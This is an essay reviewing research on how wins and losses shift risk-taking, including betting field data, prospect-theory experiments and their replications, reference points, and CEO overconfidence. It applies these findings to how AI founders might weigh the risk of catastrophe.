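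Customers with older accounts did react to losing: being behind at all lowered the variance of their bets by about 15 percent, compared with 3 percent for newer customers. In both groups, every further €10 of losses lowered it by about 3 percent. The age of an account is a crude measure of experience, since someone with a new account may have been betting at the track for decades. If the difference is real, it may be because, as Saastamoinen and Suhonen suggest, newer customers became overconfident about their skill when they won, while those with older accounts had learned that a win or two is weak evidence of skill.

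A winning day also seems to affect how much people bet next time and how soon they return. *Intelligence, conscientiousness and extraversion moderate the house money effect* (Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,220 Finnish men aged 36 to 54 for a year. After finishing a day ahead, the men staked about 45 percent more on their next betting day than they did after other days, and the gap between betting days was about 16 percent shorter. After a losing day, they staked less and took longer to return.

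Selection is unlikely to explain much of this, because the effect on stakes was still about 44 percent when Palomäki and colleagues compared each man only with himself. They also linked the betting records to tests the men had taken as army conscripts 16 to 35 years earlier. The increase after a winning day was about 58 percent for men who had scored far below average on the intelligence test and 35 percent for those far above it. It was also larger for extraverts and smaller for conscientious men.

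The amount a man had won the day before had no detectable effect on what he staked next. The size of a bettor's lead didn't matter at Vermo either. These results fit poorly with the cushion model, because a larger cushion should support larger bets. If winning instead made bettors more confident or put them in a good mood, a small win might raise their bets as much as a large one. Winners may also bet more partly because they already have money in their betting accounts and don't need to transfer more.

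### Casinos and Bitcoin gamblers

Casinos often give customers free play, which Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck describe as an attempt to exploit the house-money effect. In a field experiment reported in *Do casinos pay their customers to become risk-averse?* (2016), they gave free play to some of 917 customers entering a Swiss casino. Those customers placed smaller bets on average than the others and lost less of their own money. Because free play is a windfall, the result is stronger evidence against the idea that easy money makes people reckless than against the idea that winning does.

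*Revisiting the house money effect in the field* (Flepp and Rüdisser, 2019) examined the records of 5,169 slot-machine players and found that they bet significantly less after hitting a jackpot. Jackpots are close to an ideal natural experiment because they are random and don't reflect skill. They are also unusually large wins, so players may treat them as a reason to stop for the evening, whereas a small lead might keep them playing. That could reconcile the result with the slot-machine study in the previous section, in which players took more risk after paper gains during a visit.

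Bitcoin gamblers can become richer without winning a bet if the price of their Bitcoin rises. Bakó and Sándor (2025), in *How Bitcoin's ups and downs are changing the way you bet*, analyzed about 2 million bets by 18,220 players on the site LuckyBit. The site offered four games with nearly the same average return, but the largest prize ranged from 2 to 998 times the stake. When Bitcoin's price was one standard deviation higher, the average riskiness of the games people chose was 0.29 standard deviations higher, and players placed fewer bets per day.

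Bakó and Sándor consider this consistent with the house-money effect, but the evidence is thin. Price changes over the previous day or week had no clear effect on the choice of game, although players are least likely to have absorbed recent gains into their baseline. The figures are also daily averages for a changing group of players, so a high Bitcoin price may have attracted people who already preferred long shots. And players who held Bitcoin were richer when its price was high, so taking more risk could have been sensible.

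### Why the results conflict

The findings differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. A study that compares only winners with losers cannot show which group changed. The game-show study avoids this problem by including a neutral group, and the Vermo study does so by including bets people made when they were neither ahead nor behind.

The length of the accounting period also matters. A bettor may be ahead for the day but far behind for the year, so the house-money effect applies to the day's mental account and the break-even effect to the year's. Palomäki and colleagues cite an earlier study in which online gamblers increased their bets both as long-term losses mounted and after recent gains. A founder could similarly have a fortune from an earlier company and a current one that is losing ground, and nobody knows which account would matter more.

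The difference between paper and realized gains may explain some of the casino results, but it fits the Finnish ones poorly. The operator had already credited the winnings to the bettors' accounts, often days before the next bet. If that counts as a payout, the realization effect predicts that the men would bet more cautiously, but they staked more. Perhaps winnings feel unrealized until they reach a bank account. If not, something other than a cushion of paper gains must have made the men bolder.

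The odds of winning may also matter, but experiments have produced conflicting results about how. Merkle and colleagues found that paper and realized gains had different effects only in a game with a small chance of a large win. Palomäki and colleagues cite a slot-machine experiment in which the house-money effect appeared when players had an 87 percent chance of winning, but not when the chance was 50 or 13 percent.

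Incentives also differ. Game-show contestants cannot lose their own money, and many have an audience urging them on. Trading firms may let successful traders take larger positions and restrict those who are losing. Under such rules, traders would take more risk after gains even if their attitude to risk had not changed. Similarly, investors offer more money to founders who have succeeded before.

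Perhaps the most important difference is whether people can credit a win to their own skill. The large increases in risk-taking come from horse racing, where bettors can believe they picked the winner through good judgment. Where chance plainly decided the result, slot-machine players bet less after a jackpot, and game-show winners were only slightly bolder than neutral contestants. These settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But we would expect this pattern if winning makes people bolder mainly by changing what they believe about themselves.

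### Risk attitude or belief in one's own skill

A bet depends on how much risk someone will accept and how likely they think they are to win, and betting records alone can't separate the two. Post and colleagues give this as a reason for studying game shows, where the odds are known almost exactly.

A small change in belief can have a large effect on a bet. Suppose a horse returns ten times the stake, and a bettor with €500 uses the Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If the bettor thinks the horse has a 12 percent chance of winning, the stake is about €11. At 13 percent, it is about €17. The stake rises by half, slightly more than the increase that Palomäki and colleagues found after a winning day. A bettor who still put the chance at 12 percent but had become willing to take more risk could place the same €17 bet.

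A win is some evidence of skill, so confidence after a win is not always a mistake, but the evidence is often weak. Suppose one bettor in ten is skilled, and skilled bettors finish ahead on 20 percent of days while the others do so on 14 percent. After one winning day, the chance that a bettor is skilled rises only from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

Winning may also encourage betting by making people feel competent. Palomäki and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that people are more willing to accept unknown odds when they feel competent. A winning bettor might therefore bet more on horses without thinking their chances had improved, but bet no more on a coin toss, where the odds are known.

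*Disposed to Be Overconfident* (2026) measures confidence directly, both in customers of a Dutch bank and in participants in experiments. The paper starts from the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Its hypothesis is that people judge their ability by the gains and losses they have realized, and pay less attention to how their whole portfolio has done. An investor with five shares that have risen and five that have fallen by the same amount has gained nothing overall. But if she sells only the five that rose, she will have realized five gains and no losses.

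Among both the experiment participants and the Dutch bank customers, people who more often sold at a gain were overconfident about their investment ability. In the laboratory experiments, this biased learning also led participants to take more risk, but the Dutch bank data do not show that the customers did the same.

The finding complicates the distinction between paper and realized gains. Cashing out should make people more cautious because they no longer have a paper gain to gamble with, but it may also convince them that they have skill and so make them bolder. A founder who has sold a company for a large sum has no paper gain left in it but remembers an impressive success. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the success the founder attributes to luck.

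For the same reason, a founder's record of bold decisions cannot show whether success changed their attitude to risk. It would help to know what odds of success they gave their ventures at the time. Their odds for similar ventures should have risen after a success if it made them more confident, but changed little if it made them more willing to take risks.

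## Experiments on risk-taking when people see themselves as losing

The unluckiest contestants on *Deal or No Deal* turned down offers that luckier ones accepted, although they had lost only prizes they might have won, not their own money. Experimenters can make people take similar risks just by describing the outcomes of a choice as losses. The effect is reliable when the loss is likely and moderate, but much less so when it is unlikely or would ruin the person.

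### A sure loss or a probable larger one

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave 95 people a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80 percent of people chose the sure 3,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble was worse on average.

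The flattening of the value curve accounts for only part of this. On the 1992 curve, losing 4,000 is 1.29 times as bad as losing 3,000, so an 80 percent chance of losing it is 1.03 times as bad, and people should narrowly prefer the sure loss. The rest comes from the decision weights, which Tversky and Kahneman fitted with this formula:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here p is the probability of the loss, w(p) is the weight people give that probability when they choose, and c was 0.69 for the median student. An 80 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of only 0.67, which makes the gamble 86 percent as bad as the sure loss. People gamble partly because they give too much weight to the 20 percent chance of losing nothing.

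Kahneman and Tversky also asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Of these, 84 percent took the 500. They asked 68 others to imagine receiving 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 percent gambled. Both problems offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so differences in wealth or odds can't explain the result. People seem to have immediately treated the imagined bonus as part of their baseline, whereas the house-money effect requires them to keep it separate.

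Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, updating only the currency amounts. Twelve of the 13 comparisons between problems came out as in 1979 when they pooled the countries, though 77 percent of the effects on individual problems were smaller. The pair with identical final amounts worked in every country. The reflection effect did worst overall, but its failures were concentrated in particular problems:

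| Choice, offered once as gains and once as losses | Countries where it replicated |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 19 of 19 |
| A 90% chance of 3,000, or a 45% chance of 6,000 | 19 of 19 |
| A 0.2% chance of 3,000, or a 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 for certain, or a 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 12 of 19 |
| A 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | 3 of 19 |

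In the last of these problems, participants split almost evenly for both gains and losses, so they had no overall preference to reverse. The two problems with tiny probabilities test for the opposite pattern, in which people gamble on gains and avoid risk with losses. For losses with a probability of about half or more, the reflection effect is one of the best-established findings in the psychology of choice.

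### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that the effect extends from money to lives. They asked people to imagine the United States preparing for a disease expected to kill 600. One program would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the sure program. A separate group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the sure program, although its outcome was the same as before.

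In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large (d = 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original). Here d measures the gap between groups in the same way as g did in the studies of easy money. In a choice between two programs, these effects correspond to gaps of roughly 28 and 50 percentage points. The effect was clear in 31 of the 36 samples and varied no more between them than expected by chance.

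Some critics have attributed the effect to wording, because "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200 and leaves out the other 400. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, tested the first complaint and found that the effect survived more precise wording. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 combinations of descriptions that mentioned the people saved, the people not saved or both. Differences in what the descriptions mentioned explained much of the variation in people's choices, which prospect theory does not predict, but a considerable effect of gains versus losses remained. DeKay's 2026 follow-up, which the replication-tracking project FORRT lists as successful, still found the effect among the 477 people who saw complete descriptions of both options.

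It is unclear whether people are harder to sway when the deaths are real to them. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a version that 1,000 Americans answered in the fall of 2020, with COVID restrictions in place of the imaginary programs. The gap was only about 5 percentage points and could have been chance, but most of the 11 other estimates Gaines collected from that year were at least as large as Klein and colleagues'. Personal experience did not seem to protect people. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, compared with 6 among those who did not, though the group was too small to rule out chance. Gaines also quotes Kahneman's recollection that Tversky had found the effect in public-health officials.

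These results don't show how a particular person would respond. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, points out that researchers rarely ask about the quarter or so of participants who choose against the prediction. Because different people read the two versions, the original percentages are consistent with anywhere from 50 to 72 percent of people switching their choice. With the smaller gap in the replication, the minimum is about 28 percent. An AI founder could easily be among those whose choice doesn't depend on the description.

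### Where a reference point comes from

Kahneman and Tversky usually took the status quo as the reference point, but allowed that it could be something a person expected or hoped for. In *Searching for the Reference Point* (2020), Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu tried to identify which reference points people use, in an experiment with prizes of up to a week's salary. The two most common were the status quo and a security level, which is the best result a person can guarantee. Someone choosing between €20 for certain and an even chance of €10 or €30 can guarantee €20, so under the security-level rule €10 counts as a loss even though it is a gain in cash.

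The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. If someone expected several possible outcomes, the result is compared with each of them, weighted by its probability:

G(x) = sum of q(r) × m(x − r)

Here x is the result, q(r) is the probability the person had given to outcome r, and m counts a gain at face value and multiplies a loss by L. Suppose L is 2 and someone receives €50. If they were certain of getting €100, the result feels like a loss of 50 and counts as −100. If they expected an even chance of €100 or nothing, it is half a disappointment and half a relief, and counts as −25. (In the full model, the €50 also has its ordinary value.)

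Evidence that people use their expectations as the baseline for judging gains and losses is mixed. Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2011) paid people for a tedious counting task, but told them that a coin toss would decide whether they received their earnings or a fixed sum. People worked longer when the fixed sum was larger, and many stopped when their earnings matched it. When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment for a 2016 replication project, the difference in effort between the larger and smaller fixed sums was small enough to be due to chance. Baillon and colleagues also found little support for the theory.

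In this theory, the baseline depends on beliefs. An AI founder who becomes confident that AGI will defeat aging may come to expect a very long life, which would move the baseline. The same belief is also a sound reason to build AGI, so it could affect the founder's choice both directly and by moving the baseline.

Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu argued in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999) that goals can serve as baselines too. They used short stories about people who had different goals but got the same result. In one kind of story, two people do the same number of sit-ups, but one just passes her goal and the other falls just short of hers. Most readers judged that the one who fell short would feel more strongly about the result.

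Judgments about fictional characters are weak evidence, but professional golfers behave similarly. Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer (2011) analyzed about 2.5 million of their putts. Prize money depends on a player's total strokes, so par, the standard number of strokes for a hole, should make no difference. Yet players sank putts for par about 2 percentage points more often than equally difficult putts for one stroke under par. They also tended to play the under-par putts more cautiously. Players seem to have experienced missing par as a loss, which mattered more to them than the gain from beating it.

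In three experiments, Larrick, Heath and Wu (2009) gave some people a specific, challenging goal and told others to do their best. Those with the challenging goal took more risk when choosing between gambles and when negotiating. This is the best evidence that an ambitious target can make an acceptable position feel like a loss and lead people to gamble to escape it. Founders tend to set very ambitious targets, so they could feel behind even when their company is doing well by ordinary standards.

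Risk-taking is less predictable when people compare their results with someone else's. Jona Linde and Joep Sonnemans (2012) had participants choose between lotteries while another participant received a fixed payment. Some could earn at most as much as the other person, and others were certain to earn at least as much. The first group was more cautious, although it should have taken more risk if people treated the other person's payment as their reference point.

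### How quickly the baseline moves

A loss encourages risk-taking only until a person gets used to it. In *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (2016) gave students a series of hypothetical choices between two gambles with the same average result, one riskier than the other. Everyone faced the same 18 test pairs, which mixed gains and losses. For some students, these were interspersed with pairs that offered only gains, and for others, with pairs that offered only losses. The loss-only pairs made students take more risk in the test pairs, and the gain-only pairs made them take less. Both effects continued after the gain-only and loss-only pairs had stopped.

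Every gamble had even odds, and all the students got the better result about half the time, so the losing group had no more reason than the others to feel unlucky. If these students had adjusted their reference point to include their losses, the test pairs should have felt like a fresh start or even a relief. Their extra risk-taking suggests that they were still judging outcomes against their starting point.

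Schneider and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues (2008), who found that baselines move further after a gain than after a loss. Participants imagined that a share they had bought for $30 had risen to $36, then named the next price that would please them just as much. An answer of $42 means the person now measures gains from $36, while an answer of $36 means they still measure them from $30.

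If baselines rise quickly and fall slowly, success can later leave a person feeling that they are losing. A founder whose company reaches a value of $10 billion may soon treat that as the baseline, then experience a fall to $8 billion as a loss for years, despite having started with almost nothing. That feeling of loss would encourage the founder to gamble. The house-money effect also encourages gambling, but it does so because the old gain still feels like a gain.

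### When the gamble could bring ruin

In *The Time Importance for Prospect Theory*, do Nascimento (2019) asked 67 psychology students in Brazil to imagine that they had a large debt. They could give up half of everything they owned or toss a coin, losing everything on heads and nothing on tails. All but one chose to give up half. Prospect theory's 1992 curves predict that most would gamble, because they rate losing half for certain as about 1.2 times as bad as the coin toss.

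Some of the students explained that continuing with half is easier than starting over. This is consistent with an ordinary calculation that assumes doubling your wealth is worth the same amount however rich you are. Under that assumption, an even chance of two levels of wealth is as good as having their geometric mean, the square root of their product, for certain. For someone with €100,000, an even chance of keeping it all or being left with €1,000 is only as good as having a certain €10,000, far less than the €50,000 that the safe option leaves.

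The survey is small and hypothetical, but two of its other questions show that describing a choice as a loss can lead more people to gamble, even when most remain cautious about an extreme loss. When do Nascimento offered the students $10 million for certain or a 5 percent chance of $200 million, only about 4 percent gambled. He then asked them to imagine they had inherited $200 million and had to either pay $190 million or accept a 95 percent chance of losing it all. The possible final amounts are the same, but 27 percent gambled when the money seemed to be theirs already.

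Managers provide better evidence than psychology students because they are closer to founders and make business decisions for a living. In 1980, Dan Laughhunn, John Payne and Roy Crum reported how more than 200 managers in North America and Europe chose between investments whose returns would fall below a target. Most were risk-seeking as long as the possible losses were bearable, but they became markedly more cautious when a ruinous loss was possible. These choices were also hypothetical.

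Experiments cannot ethically ruin people, but some have tested whether caution grows with the size of a real loss. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Joaquim Silvestre (2006) had participants earn money and then face losses of seven different sizes. Most took risks when little was at stake and avoided them when the amount was larger, for both gains and losses. Even the largest amounts were modest, so risk-seeking may fade well before a loss becomes ruinous.

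One explanation is that people use more than one reference point. X. T. Wang and Joseph Johnson (2012) proposed three: a minimum requirement, the status quo and a goal. In their theory, staying above the minimum matters most, so someone who has missed a goal will gamble to reach it, but not if losing would take them below the minimum.

A minimum can also encourage gambling if the safe option falls short of it. Sandeep Mishra and Laurence Fiddick (2012) gave people the disease problem and told them how many survivors were needed. People then chose whichever program could meet the need, whether the problem was worded in terms of lives saved or deaths. If the safe program's 200 survivors are too few, it is reasonable to choose the one-third chance of saving everyone, because only that option can meet the need. When people set their own minimum, those who read about deaths set a higher one than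 those who read about lives saved.

Caution about ruin therefore depends on having a way to avoid it. The Brazilian students had a safe option that let them keep half their possessions. A founder who thinks of eventual death from aging as ruin may see no safe option, so the evidence on ruinous losses gives little reason to expect caution. A founder who thinks of ruin as the end of humanity has a safe option, as long as holding back would prevent that outcome.

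### Small chances of large losses

Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between losing 5 for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, but 83 percent chose to lose the 5, much as people buy insurance. The shape of the value curve alone would lead them to gamble, since losing 5,000 is only about 440 times as bad as losing 5. But the 1992 formula gives a probability of 0.001 a decision weight of about 0.0084, which makes the gamble nearly four times as bad as the sure loss.

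As a loss becomes more likely, people go from overweighting its probability to underweighting it. When the choice is between a gamble and a sure loss equal to the gamble's average, the formula predicts that people will accept the sure loss if the gamble's chance of losing is below about one in four, and will gamble if it is higher. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is in the range where the formula predicts caution, while near-certain death from aging is in the range where it predicts risk-seeking. The one-in-four threshold comes from gambles over small sums and could be quite different for human lives.

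The caution also depends on how people learn the odds. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Among those who read the probabilities, 64 percent chose the sure loss. Among those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching the results, only 28 percent chose it. Many had stopped sampling before they saw the rare loss often enough, or at all. AI developers cannot learn the odds of human extinction through repeated trials, but they can watch one powerful model after another come out without a catastrophe. If they learn from this in the same way, they could give a small risk too little weight instead of too much.

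### How to tell whether a baseline has moved

Someone who takes more risk than before may have a new baseline, but they may also have become bolder in general, revised their estimate of the odds or come to need a larger sum. A baseline should produce a more specific pattern. People should be cautious when all the outcomes lie above it, willing to gamble when all lie below it, and most reluctant to gamble when some lie above it and some below.

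Suppose an experimenter offers three choices with even odds and wants to know whether a participant's baseline has risen from zero to €50. The 1992 value curve, with plain probabilities, gives these predictions:

| Choice | Baseline still zero | Baseline now €50 | Bolder in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20, or a gamble on €10 or €30 | Takes the €20 | Gambles | Gambles |
| €50, or a gamble on €40 or €60 | Takes the €50 | Takes the €50, with the strongest preference | Gambles |
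| €70, or a gamble on €60 or €80 | Takes the €70 | Takes the €70 | Gambles |

The other two choices can show whether a person's baseline has moved or the person is just bolder in general, which the first choice alone cannot. Payne, Laughhunn and Crum used this idea in 1980, when they shifted every outcome in a pair of gambles up or down by the same amount. People's preferences between the gambles changed when the shift moved outcomes across a target.

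The experimenter also has to rule out the other explanations. As in the experiments on gains, random assignment guards against selection, and stated odds guard against new beliefs, provided that people believe the odds. If a goal is meant to move the baseline, reaching it must not bring a bonus or pay off a debt, because gambling for such a useful reward could be a sound decision. The evidence would be stronger if people's feelings also changed, so that someone who used to be pleased with €40 now found it disappointing. Arkes and colleagues' question about share prices is one way to measure this.

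Researchers can't have founders make a series of real gambles on human survival, but a questionnaire could provide some of the same evidence. It would ask founders how likely they think a catastrophe and a cure for aging are, and the highest chance of catastrophe they think is worth accepting. Before answering, a randomly chosen group would read a description of deaths from aging as losses, and the rest would read the same facts presented as the normal course of life. If the two groups gave similar odds but the first accepted more risk, the most likely explanation would be a difference in their reference points. If the first group also accepted more risk in gambles unrelated to aging, the description probably made them more willing to take risks in general.

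## What successful chief executives and founders do next

Chief executives and founders make large bets with real money, and many have already won at least once, but the best-known experiment on business decisions concerns failure. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked students to act as a company's finance chief. Some chose which of two development programs would receive $10 million, while others read that someone else had made that choice. The students then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the programs. When the funded program had done badly, the students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million, and the others gave it about $9 million.

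Later attempts to repeat this demonstration of escalation of commitment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the case to 365 people, who put more money into whichever program was doing better, no matter who had chosen it. The researchers left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first decision, which may matter if people escalate to defend a choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result. In an economics laboratory, Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news about an investment when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves.

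People can also escalate their commitments when they have no failure to justify. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both added to escalation, but neither was necessary for it. A run of good results might therefore lead to larger or riskier commitments, a pattern called escalation after success. Audia, Locke and Smith point out in *The Paradox of Success* (2000) that people who escalate after a success expect conditions to stay the same, while those who escalate after a failure expect them to change.

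### Sticking with what worked

Audia and colleagues studied 25 US airlines from 1974 to 1983 and 125 US trucking firms from 1976 to 1985, before and after deregulation ended decades of federal control over prices and entry. They measured success by how far a firm's return on sales exceeded the industry median in the five years before deregulation. They measured strategy with seven ratios for each industry, such as an airline's marketing costs per mile or a trucking firm's average load, and counted a firm as persistent if these ratios varied little in the five years after deregulation.

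In both industries, firms that had been more profitable in the past changed less. Among otherwise similar airlines, one whose past profitability was a standard deviation higher was 0.83 standard deviations more persistent. The figure for trucking firms was 0.24. The performance of persistent firms then declined more than that of others, although in trucking this link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

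The evidence that persistence caused the decline is less convincing than the evidence that success led to persistence. Audia and colleagues measured decline by subtracting a firm's performance before deregulation from its performance afterwards, and they did not adjust for how good the earlier years had been. A firm coming off five exceptional years was likely to decline whatever its strategy, and such firms were also the most persistent. The airline sample also included only carriers that stayed certified for the whole decade. If some airlines made bold changes and failed, leaving them out makes change look safer than it was.

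Persistence is different from choosing to take more risk. An airline that kept its old routes and prices after deregulation may have been in more danger than before, but its managers had not accepted a gamble they would once have refused, and they may have thought they were being cautious.

Audia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which persistence did mean raising the stakes. Each of 168 graduating students ran a simulated cellular phone company for 13 rounds, starting with 7 percent of the market and aiming for 25 percent. The researchers randomly gave some students better strategic advice at the start, which improved their results. For eight rounds, the best strategy was to enter new markets and spend more and more on advertising and salespeople. Then the government let companies from other regions compete, growth slowed, and price cuts and alliances began to work better.

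The more successful students were more likely to keep increasing their advertising and sales budgets at the same rate as before, and those who did this most lost the most profit. Rapid expansion had worked for them, and continuing it required larger and larger commitments. An AI founder whose company has grown by building ever-larger systems could likewise take bigger risks without becoming any more fond of risk.

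Random assignment rules out selection, but the successful students had also received detailed advice, and some may have kept spending because they trusted it. Their companies probably also had more money to spend.

Students' answers to questions during the game suggest that the successful ones persisted out of confidence and ambition. They were more satisfied and more certain that their strategy would keep working. They also set higher targets for the next round, and students with higher targets tended to persist more. Successful students bought slightly fewer reports from executives who had questioned the company's judgment, although reports from its supporters cost the same $25,000. Most students had noticed the change in regulation, and those who were more aware of it persisted about as much as the others. The problem was therefore that students failed to see what the change meant for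 their strategy, not that they were unaware of it.

Success can also make managers too willing to change direction. According to *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, firms that have survived a history of competition are well adapted to their own market, which makes moving into a new one more hazardous. Their managers are nevertheless especially inclined to attempt such moves. They accept more risk than before only because they take past victories as proof that the firm can adapt, and so underestimate the danger.

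### Attention to a target or to survival

Other research finds that firms change less when they are doing well. Audia and colleagues describe a study of the furniture and software industries in which firms that beat their industry's average from 1980 to 1984 were less likely than others to reorient their strategy in the next two years. Researchers found similar patterns in 450 California hospitals over 11 years and 67 semiconductor producers over 14 years. Radio stations also became less likely to change as their performance improved.

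A common explanation is that managers see little reason to change once results have reached their target. If the target is their reference point, the reflection effect similarly predicts that they will avoid risk when results are above it. But these studies measured change, which can reduce risk, as when a company sells a speculative division.

In *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992), James March and Zur Shapira proposed a model in which managers' risk-taking depends on whether they focus on a target or on the point at which the company would fail. Managers who focus on survival take more risk as the company moves further from failure. Those who focus on the target take more risk the further the company is below it, become cautious just above it, and take more risk again as the surplus grows.

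The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works. Suppose a company fails if its resources run out, and its target is to have $120 million. The manager can choose how widely next year's result may spread around an average of zero. When focusing on survival, the manager takes as much risk as possible while keeping the chance of failure at 5 percent. When focusing on a target that the company hasn't reached, the manager takes just enough risk for a 30 percent chance of reaching it. Above the target, the manager takes as much risk as possible while keeping the chance of falling back below it at 5 percent. If results follow a bell curve, these rules give the following standard deviations:

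| Company's resources | Manager focuses on survival | Manager focuses on the $120 million target |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $12 million | $191 million |
| $100 million | $61 million | $38 million |
| $130 million | $79 million | $6 million |
| $300 million | $182 million | $109 million |

A company with $20 million left takes about 16 times as much risk if its manager is focused on the target instead of survival. A manager focused on the target becomes very cautious after a modest success that carries the company just past it, but bold after a much larger success.

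Targets can also rise with success, as they did among the students running phone companies. If the company has $300 million and the manager's target rises from $120 million to $500 million, the manager chooses a spread of $381 million instead of $109 million. A successful founder could therefore be bold because of a large cushion above an old target or a large gap below a new one. Losing part of the cushion or closing part of the gap should make the founder more cautious.

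The model is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what a manager was thinking about, and almost any decision fits one focus or the other. It also concerns only the company's survival, and a founder might pay close attention to the danger of bankruptcy but very little to dangers that fall on everyone else.

### Acquisitions, confidence and awards

Buying another company is closer to a gamble than keeping a strategy is, because a chief executive commits a large sum without knowing what the purchase will be worth. Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, examined individual chief executives' deals over time. On average, investors reacted neutrally to a chief executive's first acquisition and negatively to later ones. Chief executives whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their later deals still lost money for shareholders.

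The chief executives also bought more of their own company's stock before later deals than before their first. That is hard to explain if they were knowingly enlarging their companies at shareholders' expense. Billett and Qian conclude that their overconfidence developed through experience, as they took too much credit for their early success.

Following each person from deal to deal does not entirely remove selection bias, because only some chief executives make a second acquisition, and they may have been more confident from the start. They may also buy the most suitable company first and have poorer candidates left for later deals. Even if success did change them, it seems to have changed their beliefs about their own skill rather than how much risk they would accept at known odds.

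In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) classified chief executives as overconfident if they kept valuable stock options until they expired. A chief executive's wealth usually depends heavily on one company, so a prudent executive would normally cash in such options early and invest the money elsewhere. The overconfident executives made more acquisitions, especially of companies in other lines of business, and the difference was largest when their firms had plenty of cash or could easily borrow. In the version published in 2008, their odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher. Their companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.9 percent when they announced a bid, compared with 0.12 percent for other chief executives.

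The house-money effect could also explain this result. An option that has risen in value is a paper gain, which could make an executive who keeps it more willing to gamble, even without overconfidence. But Malmendier and Tate found the same pattern when they identified overconfident executives by whether the press described them as "confident" or "optimistic". That measure does not depend on options, although journalists may use such words more often about people who have recently done well.

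A founder who refuses to sell any shares resembles these executives but may have other reasons, such as keeping control of the company. The market's reaction to a typical bid also doesn't show that confidence always lowers returns. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident chief executives can earn higher returns than others during waves of acquisitions, when many companies are buying at once.

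Oversight also affects what confident people do. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) examined the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that tightened the supervision of public companies. After the law took effect, overconfident chief executives reduced investment and exposure to risk, and their acquisitions and companies performed better. If the law caused these changes, their earlier boldness depended partly on how much freedom they had. Success often brings founders more freedom, since investors compete to back them and may let them keep control. A founder could therefore take larger risks after succeeding simply because fewer people can stop them.

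Researchers can use awards to study the effects of recognition separately from those of results. In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives who won prominent business awards with others who had seemed equally likely to win. After the awards, the winners' companies did worse than before and worse than the comparison group's companies. The winners received more pay and spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. An award may also provoke the winner's rivals, but these results suggest that it distracts winners more than it encourages them to take larger gambles.

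The comparison group reduces selection bias, but journalists may still choose winners at the peak of a lucky streak that past results don't fully show. Performance would then decline somewhat even if the award had no effect.

### Founders who start again

Repeat founders look bolder than first-time founders in some ways and more careful in others. McGuire (2019), in *Returns to Entrepreneurial Experience over the Business Cycle*, compared the two groups in US firms from 2004 to 2011. Repeat founders put 11.4 percent more of their own money into their businesses, used 11.2 percent less outside credit and were more likely to spend money on research and development. But they were also more likely to choose a legal form that protected their personal assets, and they relied more on selling shares and less on borrowing.

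Firms with a repeat founder were 7.5 percentage points more likely to survive. The gap grew by 1.5 points for every 1 percent fall in average income in the firm's state. Staying in business through a downturn could reflect greater tolerance for risk, but it could equally reflect skill or savings. When unemployment rose, the gap shrank slightly, perhaps because experienced founders found it easier than beginners to get another job.

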